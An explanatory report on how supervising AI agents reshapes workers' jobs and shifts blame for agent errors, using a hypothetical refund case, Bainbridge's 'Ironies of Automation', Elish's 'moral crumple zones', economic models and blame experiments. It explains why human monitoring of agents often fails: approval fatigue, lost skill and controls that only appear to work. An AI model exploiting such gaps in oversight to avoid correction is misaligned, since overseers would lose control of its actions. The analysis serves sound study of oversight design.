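# How supervising AI agents changes workers' jobs and who is blamed for errors

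## Supervising an AI agent as a job

Supervising an AI agent means overseeing software that does work a person would otherwise do, and stepping in when it goes wrong. People now do this in customer service, software development, finance and scientific research, and many used to do the work themselves. They are often held responsible for the result, even if they could not have prevented the errors in it.

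A trial at Taobao, the shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba, shows on a small scale how supervising an AI agent changes a job. Before August 2024, a customer service worker there answered every chat personally. They read the question, worked through a set procedure, typed the replies and closed the case. They had about three chats open at once. An average chat lasted just under eight minutes, and the worker was away from it for nearly half that time, usually to answer another customer. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which an AI agent began answering the most standard enquiries for some of the workers. These made up fewer than one chat in ten. The workers could watch the agent's chats through a separate interface while still answering all the others themselves. Monitoring software alerted them when a chat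 looked likely to fail, and they could also take over without an alert. About 35% of the chats the agent started ended without a takeover, and the worker took over and finished the rest. In both cases, one designated worker "retained responsibility for service completion".

Surveys differ on how common such jobs are. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, report that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion say they are scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. This survey, by the consulting firm McKinsey, probably over-represents companies with an interest in AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), based on a nationally representative survey, reports that only 17% to 20% of American businesses use AI of any kind.

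In customer service, changed jobs seem more common than lost ones. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of 275 service leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 71% were moving staff into different roles within service and support and 21% had cut headcount because of AI. The survey does not show how many of the new roles involve supervising AI agents.

### Four forms of supervision

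An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps, taking actions such as sending messages or changing records. Software that replies to a customer and cancels their order is an agent in this sense, but software that only drafts the reply for a worker to send is not. "Supervisor" here means the worker who oversees the agent, whatever their rank. The developer is the company that builds the agent or its underlying model. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent, and is usually the supervisor's employer.

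In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study of how biologists and computer scientists test agents in a laboratory, Passi and Singh point out that people give an agent discretion as well as tasks. The user sets a goal, and the agent's underlying model produces the procedure. A supervisor therefore has to check both whether an action worked and whether it was the right action to take. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce risk. By their definition, oversight is effective to the extent that harm becomes rarer or less severe.

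Supervisors do this in four main ways. An invented case helps to compare them. A customer wants a refund for a faulty kettle and is within the return period. The agent is about to refuse because it has counted the days from the order instead of the delivery.

One option is for the supervisor to approve each action beforehand. The agent proposes an action, such as refusing a return because the return period has expired, and waits for an answer. In principle the supervisor can take as long as they like, but in a busy shop a queue builds up behind every prompt. If the prompt doesn't show the delivery date, the supervisor has to open the order record and count the days again to find a mistake.

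People who face many such prompts tend to say yes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of a coding agent approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Most single actions are probably harmless, so the 97% does not prove carelessness, but the contrast suggests that people check a whole plan more carefully than one step of it. In August 2026 Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, replaced approval of each action with an automated check as the default on its individual and team subscription plans.

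A supervisor can instead watch the conversation or a log of the agent's actions live, and stop the agent before the refusal goes out. They may have a few seconds to do this, with other chats open. Passi and Singh argue that a scrolling log of everything the agent does is little help, because people must work out what matters while the agent is still acting. They describe a biologist who relied on one simple plot to check an analysis. The left and right legs of a walking fly should alternate, so if the two lines on the plot did not, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the plot could still look plausible when every label was off by one video frame.

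People seem to move towards this second form as they gain experience. The Decoder, citing Anthropic's data on the same coding agent, reports that new users let about 20% of sessions run without manual approval. After roughly 750 sessions, users do this more than 40% of the time. They also interrupt the agent more often, with interruptions rising from about 5% of work steps to about 9%.

A supervisor who reviews finished work sees the result and, if the deployer keeps one, a record of the steps behind it. They may have hours or days to check it. But if the agent wrongly refused a customer's request, the customer has already read the refusal, and the supervisor can only reverse it and apologise. The record can also be long. Passi and Singh cite a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

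Checking only the result is quicker but can miss errors. In the laboratory, an agent was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. Its answer happened to fall within the permitted range, so the team found the error only when they checked the procedure. The same could happen at the kettle shop, where an agent might correctly refuse a customer who was too late but count the days in a way that would cheat the next customer.

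In the remaining form, the supervisor takes over exceptions, seeing only the cases that the agent or a monitoring system hands to them. This handover is called an escalation. The supervisor can act from that moment on, but first has to read a conversation they took no part in while the customer waits. Gaube and colleagues note that a safe handover depends on the person understanding the situation they are taking over. Worse, if the agent in the kettle case miscounts the days but the chat otherwise goes smoothly, no alert goes off and the supervisor never sees the refusal.

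Workplaces mix these forms. The Taobao workers, for example, both watched and took over exceptions. Supervisors may not choose the mix, and their tools limit what they can do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats an agent's autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability, and describes five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any time, while a consultant may only be able to pause the agent or send it requests. Someone also has to decide, before the agent starts, which records it may change and when it must ask. Passi and Singh call this steering and count it as a form of oversight. In a shop or a bank, the deployer is more likely to control those settings than the worker who watches the chats.

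A supervisor has what may be called effective control when they have the knowledge, time, authority and means to prevent an error. A formal right to approve provides some of the authority, but the supervisor still needs the delivery date, a minute to look at it and a button that stops the refusal.

### How the job changes

Job design, or work design, is psychologists' term for the content and organisation of a person's tasks, relationships and responsibilities. Parker and Knight (2024), in *The SMART model of work design*, group the features that matter into five dimensions: stimulating, mastery, autonomous, relational and tolerable. They found this structure in a survey of 1,107 working people and again in a second sample of 709. Among 573 people surveyed three times, each dimension predicted later job satisfaction, directly or through an intermediate factor such as how meaningful people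 found their work.

The model draws on older ones. *Design Work to Prevent Burnout*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, explains that an influential 1976 model left out demands such as workload. That would be a serious gap here, because an agent can add to a worker's load as well as lighten it. The table applies the five dimensions to the move from doing a task to supervising it. The last two columns list possibilities, and a single job can show both.

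| Dimension | What it covers | Supervising can raise it if | Supervising can lower it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety of tasks and skills, information to process, problems to solve | The agent takes the routine cases and leaves the puzzling ones | The day becomes a long run of similar outputs to check |
| Mastery | Feedback from the job and from other people, a clear role | The worker learns which cases the agent gets wrong | Nobody tells the worker whether an approved refusal was correct |
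| Autonomous | Freedom over decisions, timing and method | The worker chooses what to check and when to take over | Alerts set the pace and the software offers only "approve" |
| Relational | Support from others, significance of the task, contact with the people it helps | The time saved goes to customers who need a person | The worker meets customers mainly after the agent has failed them |
| Tolerable | Little overload, little conflict between roles or between work and home | The agent takes on part of the volume | The employer adds cases, or wants both speed and careful checks |

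Whether supervising AI is tedious or engaging depends a good deal on the employer. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT study of more than twenty companies, found professional and technical workers moving from carrying out a process to overseeing it. Some of the new roles amounted to tedious review of AI output. Others involved interpreting information and troubleshooting, which took more skill and were more engaging. Jobs supervising older automation vary in a similar way. Nuclear power operators have intense jobs widely regarded as interesting and well paid, while workers who mind automated machines in factories often earn less, and employers struggle to fill their positions.

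A small exercise in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how tedious supervision can be. People with a background in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of 82 student test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the system's particular weaknesses or making sure that borderline answers got a fair grade. They also wanted a clearer idea of their role. The exercise took place in short workshops with four small groups, so it cannot show how the work feels after six months, but Faas and colleagues warn that long periods of monitoring can make a job monotonous, stressful or remote from the worker's own expertise.

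Saving time does not necessarily make the workday easier. In a Gallup survey reported in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), frequent AI users say they spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in mental effort. The survey covers AI use in general, so the results may differ for people who supervise agents.

### Who is responsible for a refused refund

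Suppose the agent wrongly refuses the refund for the kettle, and the customer complains. The supervisor had three chats open and did not stop it. Whether the supervisor is responsible may depend on what "responsible" means, and it can mean at least four things here.

Accountability means having to explain an outcome to someone who can impose consequences. The supervisor is accountable if a manager asks why the customer was refused and can cut a bonus or issue a warning over the answer. The manager may have to explain the same refusal to a director, so several people can be accountable for one error.

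Blame is a judgement that a person is at fault. The customer may blame the worker whose name appears on the chat, colleagues may blame whoever set up the agent, and the supervisor may blame themselves. People can blame someone without a formal process, and can continue to do so after a formal process has cleared that person.

Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished for harm. If the customer was entitled to the money, the shop would ordinarily owe it, whether a person or an agent typed the refusal. The supervisor would not normally owe the customer anything. Whether the shop could recover its loss from the developer would depend largely on the contract between them.

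Someone is morally responsible for an error if they deserve the blame for it, which usually depends on what they knew or should have known and what they could have done. If an alert showed the correct delivery date and the supervisor dismissed it unread, they deserve a fair share of the blame. If the refusal never appeared on their screen, it is hard to say what they did wrong. More of the fault then lies with whoever put the agent into service with the date error, or gave one worker too many chats to watch. Even so, the manager can demand an explanation from the supervisor, and the customer can be furious with the person named on the chat.

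A supervisor can be accountable, and take the blame, without being liable or morally responsible. Cheap automated decisions make this more likely. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* notes that an additional AI decision may cost very little, while a disputed one may need individual examination by a person. Organisations can respond by adding a human reviewer, but this may preserve only the appearance of responsibility. Gaube and colleagues likewise warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it.

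An accountability sponge is a worker who is blamed for errors they could not realistically have prevented. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, and so shields the system and its makers.

How many supervisors are in that position is an empirical question. The answer depends on how a job changes when workers supervise a task instead of doing it, whom people blame when an agent errs, and whether expecting blame makes workers supervise better or worse. In each case, the question is whether the person who answers for an error could have prevented it.

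## Why blame and control can come apart

People supervised machines in power stations, chemical plants and cockpits long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why this work is harder than it looks. The paper is mainly about process plants, where an operator watches an automatic control system and takes over when something goes wrong, but much of its argument also applies to a worker who watches an AI agent.

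### What automation leaves for people

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The remaining tasks tend to be the hard ones, and automation also takes away the practice that would prepare the operator for them.

An experienced operator adjusting a process by hand makes few moves and the output settles smoothly at its new level, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has only monitored the process for a long time may perform like a beginner when taking over. By then something has probably gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

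People also forget what they don't use often, and they learn how an industrial plant behaves mostly by running it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Similarly, a customer service worker who handled returns for five years may notice at once that an agent has counted from the wrong date, while a new recruit who has only watched the agent may miss the error.

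Someone taking over also needs to know what is happening. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to step in acts on very little information, as does a worker who takes over a chat with an angry customer halfway through.

Monitoring a system is no easier than taking over from it. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

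A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its work. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", because if the computer weighs more factors in less time than the operator can, the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

Not all of this applies to AI agents. The attention research concerned displays where almost nothing happened, but a worker who receives a new proposal every minute or two has plenty to look at. Loss of practice should grow with the share of the work the agent takes. The Taobao workers kept in practice because they still answered most chats themselves. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training, and an employer that bought an agent to save money may not have budgeted for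 that training.

Some operators seem to have resisted the change. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, operators would switch the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present. Bainbridge ranks monitoring without real skill among the worst types of job. It is very boring and carries a lot of responsibility, but the worker has no chance to acquire or maintain the skills it requires.

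### Four conditions for effective oversight

Bainbridge describes how supervisors lose control but does not define how much control they need. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define effective oversight in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take its main purpose to be reducing risk, and argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions.

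One is causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An observer lacks it, and so does someone whose options only appear to work. Sterz and colleagues call these pseudo-options and give the example of a broken stop button. In the kettle shop, a "flag" button would be a pseudo-option if nobody read the flags until the refusal had been sent. But an unattractive option is still real, so a supervisor who can halt a whole production line has causal power even if they would hate to use it. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) found that people overseeing a simulated drone felt less responsible for a crash when they could select only one action.

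Epistemic access means that the supervisor knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. In the kettle example, knowing the delivery date and the returns rule would be enough.

Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion or the job itself can remove it. Sterz and colleagues count oversight of a fleet of driverless vehicles as ineffective if the work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.

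The supervisor also needs fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. A recruiter who must catch unfair rejections but invite only the strongest candidates may be torn between the two goals. A service worker whose bonus depends on closing chats quickly may face a similar conflict.

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, and that oversight is effective when that person also has fitting intentions. A worker who ignores the delivery date and one who cannot see it are equally ineffective, but only the first deserves blame. The customer gets the same refusal from both, so a manager who looks only at the outcome cannot tell the two workers apart.

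Effective control largely overlaps with moral responsibility in this sense. Lack of time can undermine that control. A supervisor who has only a few seconds to read a warning may not understand it, and if the override works only for a split second, they may not press it in time.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately do not specify how much knowledge or power is enough, since an assembly robot and a university admissions tool need different safeguards. They also leave open when the conditions must hold. A supervisor who sleeps through an alert after a night of drinking has no self-control at that moment and, on a literal reading, is not responsible for missing it. Most people would still blame them for drinking. The obvious fix is to apply the conditions to the earlier moment too, but then the employer's earlier conduct also becomes relevant, since it may have known about an impossible workload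 for months and done nothing. Sterz and colleagues explicitly say that a supervisor and a deployer can share responsibility for the same risk.

### Elish's argument in four premises

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that blame often does not follow moral responsibility, so a supervisor can be blamed even without control. The term comes from cars, where a crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology, and this can happen without anyone intending it.

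Laid out step by step, the argument has four premises:

1. The supervisor has little effective control over the error.
2. Observers nevertheless blame the nearest human.
3. Their blame turns into real sanctions, such as dismissal or prosecution.
4. Those sanctions shield the deployer and the developer.

A premise can hold in one workplace and fail in another, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

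Elish's main evidence for the lack of control comes from two accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought too much water was flowing and shut off the remaining backup pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but they were acting on false information.

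The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, is a less clear case. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot could no longer work, and a pilot pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. Elish writes that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. But the plane's design made recovery harder, because the stall warning stopped when the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, and sounded again whenever a pilot began to lower the nose. Two of the three pilots had also spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots mainly monitor, so Bainbridge's point about lost practice may apply to them.

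A good way to test how much control a supervisor had is to put other competent, attentive people in the same position, with the same screen and the same number of seconds, and count how many prevent the error. If hardly any do, the supervisor had little effective control. If most do, the supervisor had control and failed to use it.

Elish bases the claim about whom people blame on press coverage. Within two weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed mainly human error in a front-page headline. A later news report on the official findings mentioned the plant's confusing design only at the end.

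Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The *New York Times* blamed a computer mistake. The technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain. The story became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are likely to form immediately after a highly publicised accident.

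Unlike a famous accident, a wrongly refused refund does not make the news. A customer and a manager assign the blame, and the manager may know that the agent gets dates wrong. A handful of famous accidents also cannot show how often the wrong person is blamed. Better evidence would come from experiments that describe the same error to different people, vary only how much control the human had, and measure the blame. If people blame the human less when the human had less control, the premise that blame and control can diverge is wrong.

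Elish provides less evidence on whether blame leads to sanctions, because the article covers perceptions of blame, not legal liability. When it was published, the safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash faced only possible charges. Some formal rules do hold the operator responsible. American aviation regulations, for example, make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft's operation, and courts have consistently upheld this. For office workers, the evidence would be personnel records showing warnings, lost bonuses or dismissals after errors that a substitute would also have missed. If those workers keep their jobs and pay, the premise fails, although the blame may still hurt them.

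The claim that sanctions shield companies is the hardest to establish because it is about cause. One possible mechanism comes from aviation, where certification rules treat an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can have failed under those rules. Contracts may also protect developers. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), an analysis of terms of service, found that the terms make users responsible for the output however much the agent did on its own. The "user" may be the deployer, in which case the terms protect the developer by making the deployer responsible. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, likewise sees essential gaps in liability, especially for developers.

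But a developer may escape liability for reasons unrelated to any worker. To confirm the premise, researchers would need to compare similar errors with and without a supervisor to blame, and test whether companies paid less or fixed less when there was one. The kettle shop would ordinarily owe the refund whether or not a worker was blamed, so blaming one could only protect the shop's reputation or let it avoid fixing the agent.

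### How responsibility thins out along a workflow

The accidents Elish studied involved a few operators and one machine. An agentic workflow can have many more parts, with one model drafting a plan, another retrieving data and a separate tool carrying out a transaction. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) outlines a conceptual framework from the journal *Digital Society* that describes a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility diminishes across the steps of such a workflow.

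Suppose three agents handle the kettle refund. The first looks up the order and passes on the correct order date. The second does its arithmetic correctly but counts the return period from that date instead of from delivery. The employee who wrote the returns rule had assumed everyone knew it ran from delivery. The third agent writes a polite refusal with a plausible reason, and a worker approves it. Nobody did anything very wrong, but the customer still loses the money. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) similarly describes how responsibility becomes diffuse across owners, users and designers when agents trigger one another's behaviour.

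"Drains away" could mean that nobody is responsible, or that several people are and it is hard to work out who they are and how much each contributed. Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, the second reading fits better wherever several people each knew about a risk and could have reduced it. For example, the employee who wrote a vague rule and a manager who skipped the testing could both be responsible for the same refusal.

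Better records would make this easier to settle. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes tracing an agent's steps to the parties behind them while the agent is running. In its example of a multi-step web task, the end user's share of responsibility stays negligible unless they authorised the action or knew about the risk. If such records reliably showed who could have prevented what, the cascade would be largely a record-keeping problem, though someone would still have to decide how much each recorded contribution should count. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* suggests distinguishing who started an action, who approved the plan, who executed the change and who put it into use.

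Records can also expose the supervisor to more blame. If a log contains a dozen automated steps and one human approval, the approval is the easiest entry to find. According to SmarterArticles, a court, a regulator or a newspaper will look first for a name on a form. Responsibility could become spread across the workflow, and the one person named in the log could then take the blame.

### Formal and real authority

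Economists have studied a similar gap inside ordinary companies. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each put effort into finding out which project is best. A boss who learns enough chooses the project, and otherwise approves the subordinate's proposal if their interests are reasonably close. The boss keeps formal authority either way, but whoever has the information has real authority. An overloaded boss learns less about each project and so approves more proposals on trust.

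A worker with an approve button has formal authority over an AI agent's proposals, but the agent, and ultimately whoever configured it, has real authority over the proposals the worker has no time to read. The analogy with a boss and a subordinate is not exact. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) points out that economic models of delegation assume a subordinate with interests of their own, whom the boss can steer with incentives. An employer can't use pay to steer an AI agent. The paper replaces conflicting interests with the risk that the agent's behaviour drifts away from the rules its owner set. It also notes that reviewing every action would defeat the purpose of using an agent, so an employer will normally want many actions to go ahead unread.

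Incentives do affect how the supervisor behaves. In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), the economist Bengt Holmström considers how to pay a worker whose effort the employer cannot see. Under his informativeness principle, pay should depend on a measure if, and only if, it adds information about the worker's effort beyond what other measures provide. Tying pay to anything else makes the worker's income depend more on luck without giving them more reason to try, and a worker who dislikes risk will want to be compensated for it. In practice, penalties should therefore depend on what a worker can influence.

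### A worked example

In this hypothetical example with invented numbers, an agent makes 300 proposals a day, and six of them (2%) are wrong. One worker supervises the agent. The worker takes six minutes to check a proposal carefully and catches 90% of the errors in the proposals they check.

An eight-hour shift has 480 minutes, enough for 80 checks. If the worker picks proposals at random, those 80 contain 1.6 of the six errors on average. The worker catches 90% of these, or 1.44, and the other 4.56 errors get through. No penalty, whether a fine or the threat of dismissal, can add time for more checks. Checking everything would take 1,800 minutes, or almost four shifts.

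Penalties can reduce errors when a worker makes fewer checks than they could. A worker who makes 40 checks a day would catch 0.72 errors on average, and raising that to 80 checks would catch another 0.72. But the number of missed errors is a poor guide to effort. A worker who makes 80 checks misses 4.56 errors a day on average and one who makes 40 misses 5.28, while both totals typically vary by about two from day to day.

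By Holmström's principle, the employer should judge the worker by how many checks they make and how good those checks are. If it counts missed errors at all, it should allow for days when the agent makes unusually many errors. It could measure the quality of the checks by planting known errors, though Bainbridge warns that operators will stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate.

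Now suppose that each missed error does $1,000 of harm, and that a fix costing $2,000 a day would halve the agent's error rate.

| Arrangement | Errors made | Caught | Missed | Daily harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 6 | 0 | 6 | $6,000 |
| The worker makes 80 checks | 6 | 1.44 | 4.56 | $4,560 |
| The worker makes 80 checks and the employer buys the fix | 3 | 0.72 | 2.28 | $2,280 |

The fix prevents $2,280 of harm for $2,000, so it is worth buying if everyone's losses count. But suppose the employer bears only 20% of the harm, because many customers never notice the error or give up complaining. The fix then saves the employer only $456 a day, so it declines. It would have to bear about 88% of the harm before the fix paid for itself. Hiring another checker to do 80 more checks would also prevent far more harm, $1,440, than the $288 it would save the employer, which may be less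 than the cost of a shift.

The supervisor cannot make this decision for the employer. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, in which someone corrects or halts individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone retrains or redesigns the system to prevent future harm. The worker in the example does real-time oversight. The cheapest way to prevent most of the errors may be to retrain or redesign the system, but the worker has no say in that.

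The example can also show how much the shield in Elish's argument is worth to the employer. Suppose that without a supervisor to blame, the employer would have to bear 40% of the harm. On 4.56 missed errors, that comes to $1,824 a day instead of $912. Having someone to blame would then be worth $912 a day to the employer, more than three times the $288 it gains from the worker's checks. Even so, removing the shield would not be enough to get the agent fixed, because at 40% the fix would save the employer $912, well short of $2,000.

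### Higher pay as compensation

An economist might reply that the employer ends up paying for unfair blame, because workers who expect to be blamed for an agent's errors will want higher wages, as people may for dangerous jobs. The employer can lower those wages by fixing the agent.

This would work with different numbers. If the worker had to compensate customers for the 80% of the harm that the employer escapes, the worker would owe $800 for each missed error, or $3,648 a day on average. A worker who knew this would refuse the job without at least that much extra pay. The fix would halve that amount, saving the employer $1,824 a day in wages and $456 in its own share of the harm. The employer would buy the fix because it would save $2,280 a day in total.

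Few workers could pay $3,648 a day. A blamed worker is more likely to lose a bonus or, at worst, the job. If the worker values that risk at $100 per missed error, the extra wage comes to $456 a day, and the fix would save the employer half of it. Together with its own $456 in savings, the employer would save $684 a day, which is far too little. The extra wage compensates for what the worker might lose but leaves out most of what customers lose. If the penalty is a fine that the employer keeps, the fine and the extra wage cancel out.

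The worker also has to know the agent's error rate before accepting the job and have other job options. Someone whose employer adds an agent to their existing work may have neither the information nor the options.

High pay for supervisors would not prove the economist right, either. Bainbridge noticed that workers whose jobs had shrunk to monitoring insisted on high pay as a remaining symbol of their old status. Better evidence for the economist's view would be that, among workers with similar skills and experience, those who supervised less reliable agents earned more.

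### Answerability without blame

Another reply is that nobody will check unless someone is answerable. If nobody checked in the example, all six errors would get through and the daily harm would rise from $4,560 to $6,000.

Experts give managers similar advice. SmarterArticles reports on a panel of experts that MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group surveyed in September 2026. Of the 29 who responded, 72% agreed that responsible governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. The article on the survey recommended naming an accountable human for every decision and governing the whole system, including the developers and the deployer. SmarterArticles points out that naming a person is far easier than governing the whole system.

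The need for someone to check justifies holding the worker to 80 careful checks, but not punishing them for the 4.56 errors that would get through anyway. Punishment might even backfire. Sterz and colleagues suggest that accountability can make supervisors more attentive but can also discourage them from stepping in. Supervisors who must file a report whenever they override the system may let its decision stand if they doubt they can justify overriding it. Experiments on how people check automated work can test both effects.

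A person can also be answerable without being at fault. Under what Baum and colleagues call strict moral answerability, someone who puts an agent to work owes others an explanation of what it does because they had the chance to take precautions beforehand. These precautions are the rules and limits they set before the agent starts, including when it must hand a case to a person. They revise these after inspecting the agent's work. In one example, a research group leader has an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour, too many to review one by one. The leader sets the rules and answers for the results.

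In a shop or a bank, different people are likely to do those two things. The deployer decides what the agent may do and how many proposals each worker gets, while the worker approves or rejects them. By Baum and colleagues' reasoning, the duty to explain the 4.56 missed errors would fall mainly on whoever decided that one worker could supervise 300 proposals a day. The worker would still have to account for the 80 checks. A supervisor who also writes the agent's instructions would have more to answer for, if they had the time and authority to write better ones.

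## Experiments on who is blamed

Elish's evidence that people blame the nearest human came from press coverage of famous accidents, but researchers have also tested the idea in experiments. In one recent set, people held an employee more responsible for a shared error when the employee's partner was an AI. Other experiments suggest that people themselves feel less responsible if they had no choice or if their employer treats the AI as a colleague.

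### Sharing blame with an AI partner

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online studies about errors in a bank's lending department. Participants read about a team of two that checked documents such as payslips and decided how much each client could borrow. For half of the participants, the team was two employees, and for the other half, an employee and an AI system. An internal audit then found the team responsible for a mistake, but the story didn't show which member had made it.

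Participants divided responsibility between the two team members by moving a slider. In the table, 100 means the employee was entirely responsible and 0 means the partner was.

| Study | Participants | Error | Employee judged | Score with an AI partner | Score with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Discriminatory lending | The participant | 48 | 41 |
| 2 | 602 | Falsified financial information | Someone else | About 65 | 51 |
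| 2 | (same sample) | Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 65 | 54 |
| 3 | 296 | Loans that clients could not afford | The participant | 59 | 48 |
| 4 | 601 | Discriminatory lending | The participant | 56 | 45 |
| 4 | (same sample) | Discriminatory lending | Someone else | 64 | 55 |

The employee got more of the responsibility with an AI partner every time, by 7 to 14 points. It made no significant difference whether the team had falsified a client's finances or only mixed up some file numbers.

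The effect held even when participants judged themselves, which is surprising because people usually try to avoid blame. They gave themselves a little less than half of the responsibility when they worked with a human colleague and more when they worked with an AI, although in the first study the increase only brought them up to about half. People judged others more harshly than themselves. In the fourth study, they gave an employee called Jo 64 points for an error made with an AI, but gave themselves 56 for the same error.

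The paper attributes the effect to perceived autonomy, or how free someone seems to be to choose what they do. People tend to excuse an employee who was just following orders. Participants may have seen the AI as similarly bound by limits other people set, and assumed that the human could have questioned the result. Participants in the second study also rated which team member had more freedom to plan the work and to decide without consulting anyone. The employee scored 70 to 72 with an AI partner, but only 53 or 54 with a human one. Statistically, this difference accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which responsibility shifted, leaving more than half of the effect unexplained.

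Even the 5.3 points are uncertain, because participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility. Those who had blamed the employee might then have rated the employee as autonomous to be consistent. Nyilasy and colleagues found evidence against two other explanations. Participants with an AI partner did not feel a significantly greater threat to their self-worth. They thought the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, but those ratings did not predict how much responsibility they assigned.

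If perceived autonomy is the right explanation, it would help show why supervisors can be blamed for errors they had little control over. An observer who assumes that a busy supervisor could have stepped in, simply because the supervisor is a person, will overestimate how much control they had.

The slider may exaggerate the effect. It had only two ends, so participants could not use it to blame the bank for buying a bad system or the developer for building it. One of the three questions in the second study asked who should take most of the punishment, which is an odd question to ask about software. The first study used a single question about responsibility and found the smallest gap, 7 points. The fourth study used the same story about discriminatory lending as the first but asked three questions, and found a gap of about 10 points among participants who judged themselves. The wording may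 explain some of that difference, but so could chance.

Nyilasy and colleagues argue that the fair answer was an even split, since the story gave no reason to blame either partner. This is debatable when one partner is an AI, because most philosophers think software cannot be morally responsible for anything. That view doesn't imply that the employee bears all the responsibility. Participants who gave the AI 35 points may have been using it as a stand-in for the people who built it or chose to use it.

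Participants in all four studies imagined a bank, and the researchers did not preregister the studies. Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out the best-looking result afterwards. The first study's result was only just significant (p = 0.036), but the other three were much stronger, so selective reporting probably does not explain the whole pattern. A bigger limitation for this report is that the employee was the AI's teammate, not its supervisor. The studies also did not vary how much time or information the employee had. They show that people blame an employee more when the teammate is an AI, but not that people ignore the employee's lack of control.

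*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern for cars. Participants judged fatal crashes in which one driver controlled the car and a second could override the first. Either driver could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When the driver in control made a mistake and the other failed to correct it, participants blamed the machine less than the person.

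A supervisor who lets a wrong refusal through is much like the human in that last case. But a worker with three other chats open may not have a reasonable chance to notice the mistake, while a driver watching the road usually does.

### How responsible supervisors feel

The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues varied how much choice people had. The 274 participants watched ten short videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each video, an alarm sounded when the drone got into trouble, for example in bad weather. Ten seconds later the video stopped, six possible actions appeared, and participants had seven seconds to choose. A simulated AI had greyed out any actions it classified as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six and others with four, two or one. Participants could also reject every action, but this could not save the drone, and they did it in fewer than 2% of decisions.

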